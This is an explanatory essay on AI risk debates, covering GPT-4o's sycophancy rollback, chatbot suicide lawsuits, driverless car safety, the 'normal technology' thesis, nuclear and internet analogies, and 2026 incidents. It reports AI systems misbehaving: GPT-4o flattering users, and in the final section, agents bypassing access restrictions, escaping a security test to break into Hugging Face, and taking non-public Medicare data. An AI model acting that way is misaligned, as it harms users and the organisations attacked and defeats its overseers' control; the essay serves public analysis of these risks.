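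The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for present systems but thinks OpenAI relies too heavily on the assumption that progress will be smooth. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he argues that a new model can make old precautions useless even if no single moment separates weak AI from AGI. The same gain in ability might defeat a safeguard and make the failure more dangerous. He also warns that developers will respond to exponential growth too late if they wait for visible harm. He thinks the method is good only if developers use it partly to "figure out when to stop".

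OpenAI's statements are compatible with these objections. In 2023 it wrote that an AI system able to speed up AI research could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and in 2025 it called lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive. It also said it might restrict a risky model to trusted users, or release tools the model had made while keeping the model private. Mowshowitz's test, which a company passes only by holding back a product it would otherwise sell, is therefore the right one to apply to OpenAI.

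### Correcting chatbots

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The chatbot began to flatter users excessively, praising bad business ideas and congratulating a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

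OpenAI later explained that it had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often reward agreement, and the ratings weakened another part of the training that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had both gone well. Some expert testers thought the model's manner was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. It later added such tests and said it would treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release.

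That repair was quick because users noticed the fault within days and OpenAI had an older version to restore. A more serious harm took longer to discover. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents found the transcripts on his phone and sued OpenAI in August. They say the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without anyone intervening. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards.

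On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations. In September it introduced parental controls and began passing sensitive conversations to models that reason longer before answering. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four of them over suicides. That month Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, barred users under 18 from open-ended chats. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself had sued the company 13 months earlier.

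In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company reported that in its own test on conversations about suicide and self-harm, a revised model gave acceptable answers in 91% of cases, up from 77% for its predecessor. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases for the test, so 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. But even a model that failed only 1% of the users in danger would fail about 12,000 people a week.

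These figures also suggest that OpenAI may not have needed hundreds of millions of users to discover the problem. At a rate of 0.15%, a trial with 10,000 people would include about 15 such users in a typical week. Researchers who followed long conversations in such a trial would have had a good chance of seeing the safeguards weaken.

Chatbots have an advantage over social media because a transcript records exactly what the product told the user. Courts and families can examine the transcript, although it cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Chatbots also have an unusual disadvantage in that some users become attached to their faults. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It did not withdraw the model from ChatGPT until February 2026.

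### Driverless cars

Regulators had far more control over self-driving taxis because companies needed a permit to run them. In August 2023 a California commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. The city's fire chief had objected that the cars kept getting in the way of her crews.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but still hit her. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it usually did after a minor crash. It dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

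California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, saying that the company had not at first disclosed the dragging. Cruise recalled its 950 cars to change the software, and later admitted giving federal regulators a false report. In December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. The state did not have to prove in court that the cars were more dangerous than human drivers, whereas people suing a social media company must prove that its product caused their injuries.

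Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, continued to expand. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and his colleagues at Waymo analysed the company's first 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They compared its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, using police reports and mileage for similar roads. They gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most and adjusted for injuries never reported to the police.

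Waymo's cars had been in two crashes that caused a serious or fatal injury, compared with about 13 expected from the human benchmark. That is 85% fewer, although with so few crashes the true reduction could be from 39% to 99%. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less common, which is notable because most of the devices that made ordinary cars safer mainly protected the people inside. Waymo has since reported about 90% fewer serious crashes over 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

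The insurer Swiss Re provided a different baseline from its records of claims against human drivers, though Waymo employees co-wrote the analysis. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo faced two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. Claims are a useful check because they mostly exclude crashes in which someone else was plainly at fault.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the 2024 American rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average about 1.5 deaths over 127 million miles, with a 22% chance of none. Waymo will need to drive several times as many miles before anyone can say with confidence how much it reduces deaths.

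Driverless cars also fail in ways that human drivers do not. In December 2023 two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. The truck was being towed at an odd angle, and both cars misjudged its path. All the cars run the same software, so they share its mistakes. One update can correct every car, but it may not work the first time. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Several came after Waymo had updated the software to prevent this, and the company had to recall about 3,000 cars for a further fix.

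Narayanan and Kapoor use the self-driving car industry to argue that safety can be good for business. Waymo was the most careful of four companies and became the leader, while Cruise and Uber took more risks and left the business. Tesla, which they also consider aggressive, faced lawsuits and investigations. They think safety helped cause these results, and Cruise's collapse supports this view. But four companies are a small sample, and Waymo also had an early start and a very rich owner.

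### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI in general to spread roughly as fast as driverless cars. They distinguish four stages, each with its own obstacles: inventing new methods, developing products, people deciding to use those products, and the wider changes that follow in firms and laws. Because its mistakes were harmless, the program AlphaZero could teach itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because a mistake on the road could kill someone.

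Factories adopted electricity slowly for a different reason. Owners had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers to benefit from it, so it did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station. Narayanan and Kapoor think firms will face similar delays with AI, however quickly the models improve.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reduces the thesis to the single claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, so society has many opportunities to intervene along the way. The claim fits chatbots and self-driving taxis well, but it fits less well with the 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked outside computers during tests, before their developers had put them on sale.

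Narayanan and Kapoor's view of deployment also determines where they would put safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a model often lacks the context to distinguish them from harmless ones. For example, a criminal who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password might ask a model to summarise the employee's public posts and then to write a persuasive email. An honest marketer might make the same two requests, and neither would include the criminal's plan. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be downstream of the model, at the points where an attack would do damage. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

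They support this approach with the scheme they take from Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, which compares four ways to govern a new technology:

| Approach | What governments do | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Estimate the danger before release and set rules to match | Most risks are hard to establish before people use the system |
| Precaution | Restrict the technology while its safety is in doubt | The same uncertainty could justify restricting almost any use |
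| Liability | Make those responsible pay for the harm afterwards | Causes are often unclear, and fear of lawsuits may deter useful products |
| Resilience | Prepare to limit the damage and recover from it | Many separate institutions have to act |

Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of resilience includes some familiar policies, such as protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report accidents and hiring experts into government. They argue that these would help however AI develops. They also favour wide access to powerful models, including models whose weights anyone can download, so that defenders have good tools and no company dominates. They admit that wide access could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

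### Resilience or nonproliferation

Nonproliferation would instead limit how many people or countries can obtain the most powerful systems. Governments might license developers, ban downloadable weights or restrict exports of advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would fail because many organisations already know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling. If a few companies supplied everyone, a single flaw could also expose every product built on their models, as flaws in Windows once exposed most of the world's office computers to the same worm.

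In their 2026 reply to Derek Thompson, who thinks that governments may have to keep some AI systems off the market, Kapoor and Narayanan described three marks of what they call an extraordinary intervention:

1. It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen.
2. It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that criminals misuse.
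3. It bypasses the normal process of making law, for example through an emergency order.

They treat these as matters of degree, and want a stronger justification for measures that have more of them. They regard voluntary testing before release as a mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. Requiring government approval for every new model would be much more extreme. They ask supporters of intervention to say where they would stop.

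The reply also concedes that slow adoption does not protect anyone from deliberate misuse, which narrows their original argument. An attacker does not have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator before using AI. Against attackers they rely entirely on resilience, and they call the American government's record on it "underwhelming". Congress has not acted even on measures that both sides support, such as outside audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies remain poorly defended.

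They attribute the failure to the number of people who have to cooperate. A president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order, but cannot secure thousands of hospitals that way. They still prefer building resilience, though it is slower, because restrictions may delay the spread of a dangerous capability by only a few months.

The value of those months depends on who is using them. A browser company can repair a flaw and reach most of its users within weeks, so a six-month delay could protect them completely. A hospital that needs two years to replace its old equipment would still be exposed for 18 months. Temporary restrictions and resilience therefore work best together, and Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this. Their comparison is less fair when it sets an ideal version of resilience against nonproliferation as governments would really enforce it.

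### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly become much more capable than people. Its members, including the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

They argue that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at cautious ones. Hospitals took years to buy and install programs that predict sepsis, but doctors can open ChatGPT on their phones without asking the hospital. The group cites a survey in which 76% of respondents used it in clinical decisions. Companies can be equally hasty. In July 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, led it to call itself "MechaHitler" for hours. Its owner briefly took it down,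 and millions of people then went on asking it for facts.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such surveys measure how many people use AI but not how they use it. In a survey by the American Medical Association, more than half of doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys used different questions, and neither measured how often doctors changed a treatment because of an AI's answer.

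The AI Futures Project also doubts that downstream defences would hold against a very capable AI. Good passwords and spam filters stop ordinary criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence service. Organisations that face such an enemy also have to make sure their own staff are loyal. The equivalent for AI is alignment, which the group considers essential once systems become much more capable than people. Using AI for defence would not help if the defending system were misaligned too.

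On nonproliferation, the group questions whether spreading a technology widely makes a society better able to respond to shocks. Its example is a government trying to cut off terrorists' funding, which is easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. This example fits cases where the government needs to stop something quickly, but it does not address the point about shared flaws, since a few large banks can also fail together. The group also does not want to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone, because it expects those companies to reach dangerous capabilities first.

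These arguments stem from a disagreement about whether AI can speed up its own development enough to overcome every other obstacle. The AI Futures Project thinks it probably will. Narayanan and Kapoor think that better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system, such as the need for experience in the real world. They acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves repeatedly.

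They predicted that AI would do no better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, but this already looks doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Giving to charity is not quite the same as acting against one's interests, but it costs the giver money.

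### What both camps accept

In November 2025, members of the two camps jointly published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. They also agreed that if anyone built and deployed such systems within the next decade, the results would not be normal at all. They mostly disagree about whether that will happen. The three members of the *AI 2027* camp gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

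The two camps agree on more policies than their public arguments suggest. Both consider alignment unsolved and expect tests to miss some misaligned behaviour. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and to keep present systems from controlling weapons, data centres or government decisions on their own. They also support independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Both think it would be dangerous for a company to make rapid gains in AI capability in secret, so they want information about the newest systems to reach the public quickly.

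Because of this agreement, there is less reason to choose between the two worldviews before acting. The agreement does not settle what a government should do when a developer wants to release a system that the auditors distrust, because one camp would give much more weight to the chance of an irreversible disaster.

### How fast is AI spreading?

Narayanan and Kapoor call the adoption rate a key metric to watch, but the August 2024 survey they cited is now out of date. The economists who ran it, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, repeated it in August 2025 and found that about 55% of American adults used generative AI, up from about 45% a year earlier on a comparable measure. The share of working hours in which people used it rose from 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% in August 2025.

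Firms are adopting AI at a similar pace. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, six percentage points a year, half of all firms would use AI in a little under five years. Electric motors took about two decades, from 1899 to 1919, to go from supplying under 5% of the power in American factories to supplying about half. But a firm counts as using AI even if it uses very little, so these figures probably exaggerate how much faster AI is spreading.

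Large companies have gone further without earning much from it so far. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%. Similarly, *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports that Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liu Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this, since writing code was only one of the steps that held back a release.

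The AI Futures Project suggests looking at what people pay, and that measure supports its side. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). The Business Times reported in August 2026 that the figure had passed $40 billion.

Defaults can also change behaviour much faster than habits do. For almost a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose them on a given day, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as evidence of slow adoption. In August 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. Daily use of the reasoning models among free users soon rose to 7%, according to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, although those users had learned no new skills. Slow adoption is therefore less reassuring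 when one company can quickly speed it up for hundreds of millions of people.

Adoption has been fastest inside the AI companies, which the AI Futures Project considers the most important users. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Even so, a change of that size in six months is hard to reconcile with adoption taking decades, at least in the one industry that could speed up all the others.

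## How nuclear and internet comparisons are used in arguments about AI

Narayanan and Kapoor support their forecast of slow change by comparing AI with electricity and the internet. People who fear a catastrophe more often compare AI with nuclear weapons. Both sides use the history of an older technology to predict what will happen with AI, and the prediction can be wrong even if the history is accurate.

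### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy needs a known case, a new case, a property that the two share, and a mechanism by which that property led to the outcome in the known case. For example, someone might argue that driverless taxis will become safer because airliners did. The shared property is that every vehicle of a given model has the same design. The mechanism is that once investigators find the cause of one crash, the manufacturer can remove the same fault from the whole fleet. The argument would be much weaker if the shared property were that both carry passengers, since steamboats also carried passengers and their boilers still exploded.

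The psychologist Dedre Gentner described this kind of reasoning in 1983 in her theory of structure-mapping. According to the theory, a good analogy carries over the relations between things, above all relations of cause and effect, and drops their individual features. Someone who compares an atom with the solar system infers that the nucleus attracts the electrons, as the sun attracts the planets, but not that the nucleus is hot and yellow. In experiments Gentner and her colleagues published in 1993, new stories tended to remind volunteers of earlier ones with similar characters, even though the volunteers judged stories with similar plots to be sounder matches. The first comparison that comes to mind may therefore be a poor one.

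In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American officials reasoned by analogy when they decided to send large numbers of troops to Vietnam in 1965. A Rockefeller Foundation article on metaphors for AI also cites this decision. Khong found that the Korean War influenced officials most. They inferred from it that American troops could save South Vietnam, and that attacking North Vietnam too hard would bring in China. George Ball, the under-secretary of state, objected that South Korea had had a stable government and had faced an open invasion, while South Vietnam had no stable government and no clear front line, but he failed to persuade the president.

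Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard, recommended in *Thinking in Time* (1986) that decision-makers list the similarities and differences before relying on a comparison. One of their cases was the swine flu programme of 1976, when officials had the pandemic of 1918 in mind. A list of differences would have included antibiotics, which can treat many of the bacterial infections that killed flu patients in 1918.

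### What researchers take from nuclear history

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She searched academic databases and the web for publications in English, including policy reports, and followed up their references. A work qualified if it was mainly about the risks or governance of AI and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain. She left out works that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, and works that made no recommendations. The 43 works fall into four problem areas:

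| Problem area | Nuclear history | Example of a lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development | Secrecy and the first attempts at control | Research on safety should not wait until powerful AI is close |
| International security | Arms races and deterrence | Rivals might deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects |
| Institutions and treaties | Inspections and arms control | Inspectors may find chips easier to check than software |
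| Domestic safety | Reactor licensing, liability and accident reports | Developers should show that risks stay below a set limit |

Critics often dismiss comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons because the two are so different. Hatz replies that researchers use the comparison in three ways that do not require close similarity.

Some arguments about AI borrow concepts from nuclear history. Under mutual assured destruction, neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still retaliate. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this idea into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a state that tried to dominate the world with superintelligent AI would expect rivals to sabotage its data centres. Other arguments cite past failures as warnings, such as the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Comparisons can also widen the range of options that people consider.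 Governments once seriously discussed giving an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work, so a similar proposal for AI is harder to dismiss as absurd.

Hatz is right about the third use, since a proposal can be worth discussing even if the two technologies have little in common. The other two uses depend on more similarity than she suggests. A concept borrowed from deterrence helps people ask good questions, but deterrence would work for AI only if states could detect a rival's progress in time and reliably stop it. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning only if the causes of its failure are also present in AI. Hatz describes a separate kind of warning, in which people find that a nuclear policy would not work for AI because the technologies differ. This kind does not require similarity, but it shows only that one option is bad.

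Her selection also favours authors who find the comparison useful, because someone who thought nuclear history useless for AI would have had little reason to write a detailed study of it. The 43 works therefore cannot show how many experts find the comparison helpful.

### Lessons from the early bomb years

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) begins by listing differences between the bomb and new technologies. The world is not on the brink of total war, the new technologies are not weapons, and companies may do more of the work than governments. Ord therefore recommends treating the bomb's history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land" and not as a map. The history is useful because five major powers tried to develop the bomb during the Second World War, which helps to show which obstacles were the hardest.

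One of Ord's lessons is about spying. Soviet agents obtained an estimated 10,000 pages on the American and British bomb programmes, which probably saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Some people have suggested that AI developers could build more powerful systems first and work on safety just before the systems reach general intelligence. Ord objects that key ideas would leak within about two months to two years, even with security like that of Los Alamos, the main wartime bomb laboratory. The leading developer would have almost no time to spend on safety, so he argues that safety research has to happen alongside the work on more powerful systems.

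Ord admits that Soviet spying may have been unusually successful because many educated people in Britain and America sympathised with communism. But his criticism of the plan still holds, because AI researchers change employers and publish some of their methods, so ideas can spread without spies.

People can also rediscover a secret. Ord notes that only two physicists are known to have thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before 1939. Once news of fission spread, three more saw the possibility within about a week. Leo Szilard's campaign for silence was therefore unlikely to work for long. Hatz reports that Katja Grace, who studied the campaign in 2015, judged its success limited or ambiguous at best. Grace thought it had probably helped bring about later censorship and had made physicists more aware of how others might use their work.

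*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the attempts to control nuclear weapons between 1944 and 1951. It finds that radical proposals can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's survival, but that the support may be weak or cynical. According to an extract in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, such proposals are helped when the technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that international politics is in crisis. The extract also notes that by 1946 everyone had seen what the bomb did to two cities, whereas a future technology may do no such visible harm before governments have to decide.

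Zaidi and Dafoe also acknowledge, as Hatz notes, that they are generalising from a single case. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from very few cases, shows how little one case can establish. If every possible rate of success is assumed to be equally likely at the start, the chance of success is one in two before any attempt and (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or one in three, after one failure. Even this estimate assumes that AI and the bomb are cases of the same kind, which is the point in dispute.

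### An inspection agency for AI

The best-known proposal based on nuclear history is an AI counterpart of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. OpenAI's leaders and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, suggested something similar in 2023. IAEA inspections are possible because nuclear bombs need particular materials. Inspectors weigh and sample uranium and plutonium, seal containers, and compare what they find with what a government has declared.

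In most of the works Hatz reviewed, researchers doubt that anyone could simply copy the IAEA. Software is much harder to count than plutonium, AI changes faster than international bodies usually do, and companies lead its development. The IAEA has also had trouble enforcing its own rules. Many researchers therefore prefer to combine features of several bodies, including those that oversee aviation and those that assess climate science. Mauricio Baker was more hopeful, arguing in 2023 that states could make AI agreements no harder to check than the nuclear agreements they had already managed, if they focused on chips and developed the methods early enough.

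Another proposal, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), is modelled on President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953. Participating countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of chips to countries that stayed out. The original programme also shows a risk of sharing nuclear technology. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States.

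### Nuclear power as the comparison for accidents

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who worry about AI accidents should compare AI to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. States raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no equivalent race in nuclear power. A country with unsafe reactors mostly harms itself, so its government has little reason to cut safety standards to get ahead. Fear of accidents led many countries to hold nuclear power back. Narayanan and Kapoor expect unsafe uses of AI to do most of their harm locally too, so they see no straightforward reason for countries to compete by lowering their standards.

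They limit this claim to accidents with AI products that are otherwise harmless. They leave out military AI, which they think needs separate analysis. They also treat deliberate misuse separately, because a country that launches a cyberattack harms somebody else. They concede that a government in a serious conflict with another great power might accept accidents at home to help its AI industry win, but in 2025 they saw no sign of this.

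The history of reactors only partly supports the argument. Before Chernobyl, Soviet officials left known faults uncorrected, although Soviet citizens would suffer most from an accident. The risk of local harm encourages caution only if the people at risk know about the danger and can pressure the authorities. Fallout from Chernobyl also reached much of Europe, so the harm was not only local.

AI accidents may cross borders more easily than nuclear accidents. Nuclear power is a good comparison for some AI accidents, such as a faulty hospital program that harms that hospital's patients. The comparison fits worst where a system can act far from the people who deployed it. An AI agent with internet access, for example, can damage computers anywhere, as happened during tests in 2026.

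### Uranium and chips

Kapoor and Narayanan think nuclear weapons are a poor guide to controlling who can have AI. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that limiting the spread of the bomb was costly but at least partly enforceable, because anyone who wanted one needed enriched uranium. They see no such physical bottleneck in AI. The main techniques are widely known, and they expect other countries to match the best systems within months.

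Klyman and Piliero (2024) disagree on this point in *AI and the A-bomb*, although they also think that the two technologies differ more than they resemble each other. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train a powerful model, and few organisations have enough. Chips are physical objects, and the industry that makes them is highly concentrated. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

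Uranium, too, was always an imperfect bottleneck. Ord reports that the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the Second World War, but lower-grade ore was too common for their advantage to last. Enriching uranium was harder than obtaining ore and took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. Small teams later developed centrifuges about 50 times as efficient as the wartime methods, and Pakistan used centrifuges to enrich uranium for its bombs. Enriched uranium became easier to produce over several decades, but inspectors still rely on it as a bottleneck.

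The bottleneck in AI, computing power, eases faster. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train today. If that trend continued and chip prices stayed the same, the computing needed would halve six times in four years, and the cost would fall to $100 million/2^6, or about $1.6 million. Controls on large chip purchases might then stop very few of the people who wanted such a model.

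A second difference is that AI models are easy to copy. Making ten bombs takes ten times as much nuclear material as making one. But once somebody publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them almost for free and needs chips only to run them. Hatz reports that Girish Sastry and colleagues, leading advocates of controlling chips, accept that published weights have no direct nuclear parallel. They also accept that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

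Kapoor and Narayanan regard export controls on chips as a modest measure, but doubt that they can keep dangerous abilities out of reach for more than a few months. Klyman and Piliero similarly think it would be almost impossible to stop a model from spreading once someone had built it. The chip bottleneck therefore limits who can build new models, but does little to contain existing ones.

Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology also differs from AI in having "hard lines" between peaceful and military work. A power station does not need bomb-grade uranium, whereas the same AI system could help a chemist design either a medicine or a nerve agent. The contrast is real, but they overstate it, because making reactor fuel takes well over half the enrichment work needed for bomb-grade uranium.

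### Who uses which comparison

Nuclear weapons and the internet are only two of many possible comparisons. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them by what they describe:

- what AI is, such as a brain or ordinary software
- how it works, such as "autocomplete on steroids"
- how people relate to it, such as a tool or an animal
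- what people use it for, such as a weapon or "the new electricity"
- what side effects it has, such as pollution

Maas does not rank the metaphors, since each draws attention to different problems. For example, comparing data to oil suggests that it belongs to whoever extracts it, while comparing it to sunlight suggests that everybody should share it. He also gives cases in which a metaphor seems to have influenced policy. The American military described the internet as a "space" in which wars take place, like land or sea, and this supported the creation of a separate Cyber Command.

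The size of metaphors' effect on opinion is uncertain. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read that crime was a "beast" favoured tougher policing more often than people who read that it was a "virus", though most people in both groups favoured it. Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the experiment with more controls in 2014 and found no effect from the metaphor.

Klyman and Piliero and Hatz document many of the comparisons that public figures and researchers have made. Each tends to come with a policy:

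| Comparison | Who made it | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A US congressional commission, 2024 | A government programme to build advanced AI first |
| IAEA | Guterres and OpenAI's leaders | International oversight |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Sam Altman of OpenAI | A national regulator for AI |
| Mutual assured destruction | Hendrycks and colleagues | Deterrence between states |
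| Internet security and encryption | Kapoor and Narayanan | Better defences, with few limits on who has AI |

People who want special controls on AI mostly choose nuclear examples, and people who want ordinary regulation and wide access choose the internet. But people who use nuclear comparisons don't all want the same policy. The commission wanted the United States to win a race that many of the others hoped to prevent.

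Even the same events can support opposite conclusions. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, uses the arms agreements of the 1970s as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*, a blog essay, concludes from the hydrogen bomb that people will apparently build any weapon they can. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *reflections on making the atomic bomb*, inferred that governments should regulate how people use AI because they cannot realistically slow it down much. The essay's conclusion is too strong, because most of the countries able to build nuclear weapons have chosen not to.

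Officials discussing Vietnam in private, where they had less need to impress the public, used the same analogies that they used in public. Khong therefore concluded that they were not simply choosing a policy first and then looking for a suitable precedent. Nobody has made a comparable study of AI policy.

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) uses nuclear technology to think about rare and irreversible disasters, the Industrial Revolution for changes in work, and the internet for the way computing spreads. This is sensible because each comparison has to explain only one thing. He is less convincing when he takes comfort from societies having absorbed every earlier upheaval, because nobody would be alive to record one that killed everyone.

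### Two claims tested

People who say "AI is like the bomb" usually conclude that governments should limit who can have the most powerful systems. Without that conclusion, the comparison is too vague to be right or wrong.

Nuclear weapons and AI are compared because one use of either could kill a very large number of people, although for AI this is still a prediction. More owners mean more chances of a disastrous decision or accident, and fewer owners are easier to watch. Governments could keep the number of nuclear powers small because each weapon needed material that was hard to make and possible to count. The ease of copying a trained model weakens the argument most, because it removes much of the means of control without making AI less dangerous.

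The comparison also leaves out biological weapons, which could kill on a similar scale but do not depend on a rare material. Governments banned them in a treaty that took effect in 1975 and has no inspection agency. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest germ weapons programme in history. This precedent is at least as relevant to AI as the nuclear one, and less encouraging. The claim is therefore a good reason to try to prevent a first disaster, but it supports limits on ownership only to the extent that controlling chips can restrict AI as controlling uranium restricted nuclear weapons.

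People who compare AI to the internet usually conclude that societies should allow wide access and strengthen their defences. The comparison is based on attackers and defenders being able to use the same general-purpose tools. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of fuzzing programs, which anyone could download but which became mainly defensive tools. Defenders benefit more because they know their own systems better and can test them first, and because a single repair can block every attacker who relied on the flaw.

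That mechanism works only if somebody can repair the target. Maas points out that publishing a software flaw has traditionally helped defenders, but that this may not hold for AI, because weaknesses in society can be much harder to patch. A company can fix a browser within days, but nobody can send out an update that makes people immune to a new virus or a persuasive lie. Kapoor and Narayanan propose defending other points instead. An attacker with a recipe for a virus still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen their orders. This is reasonable, but each danger then needs its own defence, and success against worms is little evidence that defences against other dangers will work.

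The internet cases in their 2026 essay, worms and encryption, also turned out fairly well. The essay omits online fraud, insecure routing and social media, where correction has been slow or incomplete, although Narayanan and Kapoor discussed social media in 2025. It does mention dynamite, which was useful to both miners and terrorists and which they say contributed to the growth of government surveillance. When the omitted cases are included, the internet comparison works well for attacks on software that someone maintains, but less well for harms that reach people directly.

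The internet comparison is weakest for AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, because the internet's defenders never worried that their own tools might do so. Makrehchi proposes signs that earlier computing is no longer a good guide, including AI that substantially improves its own training without human oversight and harm that grows faster than audits and incident reports can reduce it.

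## How developers and governments responded to AI incidents in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several developers got into other organisations' computers without permission. The known damage was small, so the incidents are a good test of whether companies and governments can learn from failures before they become more damaging. In most of the incidents, the agents were being tested or used inside a company, and their developers had not released them to the public in that form.

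### Finding the incidents

On 20 July OpenAI described how an internal model, built for long tasks, had bypassed restrictions on its access. A day later it disclosed a more serious incident. Agents running on its models had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026). OpenAI then searched its records and found that in June an internal agent researching medical spending had got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and taken non-public data.

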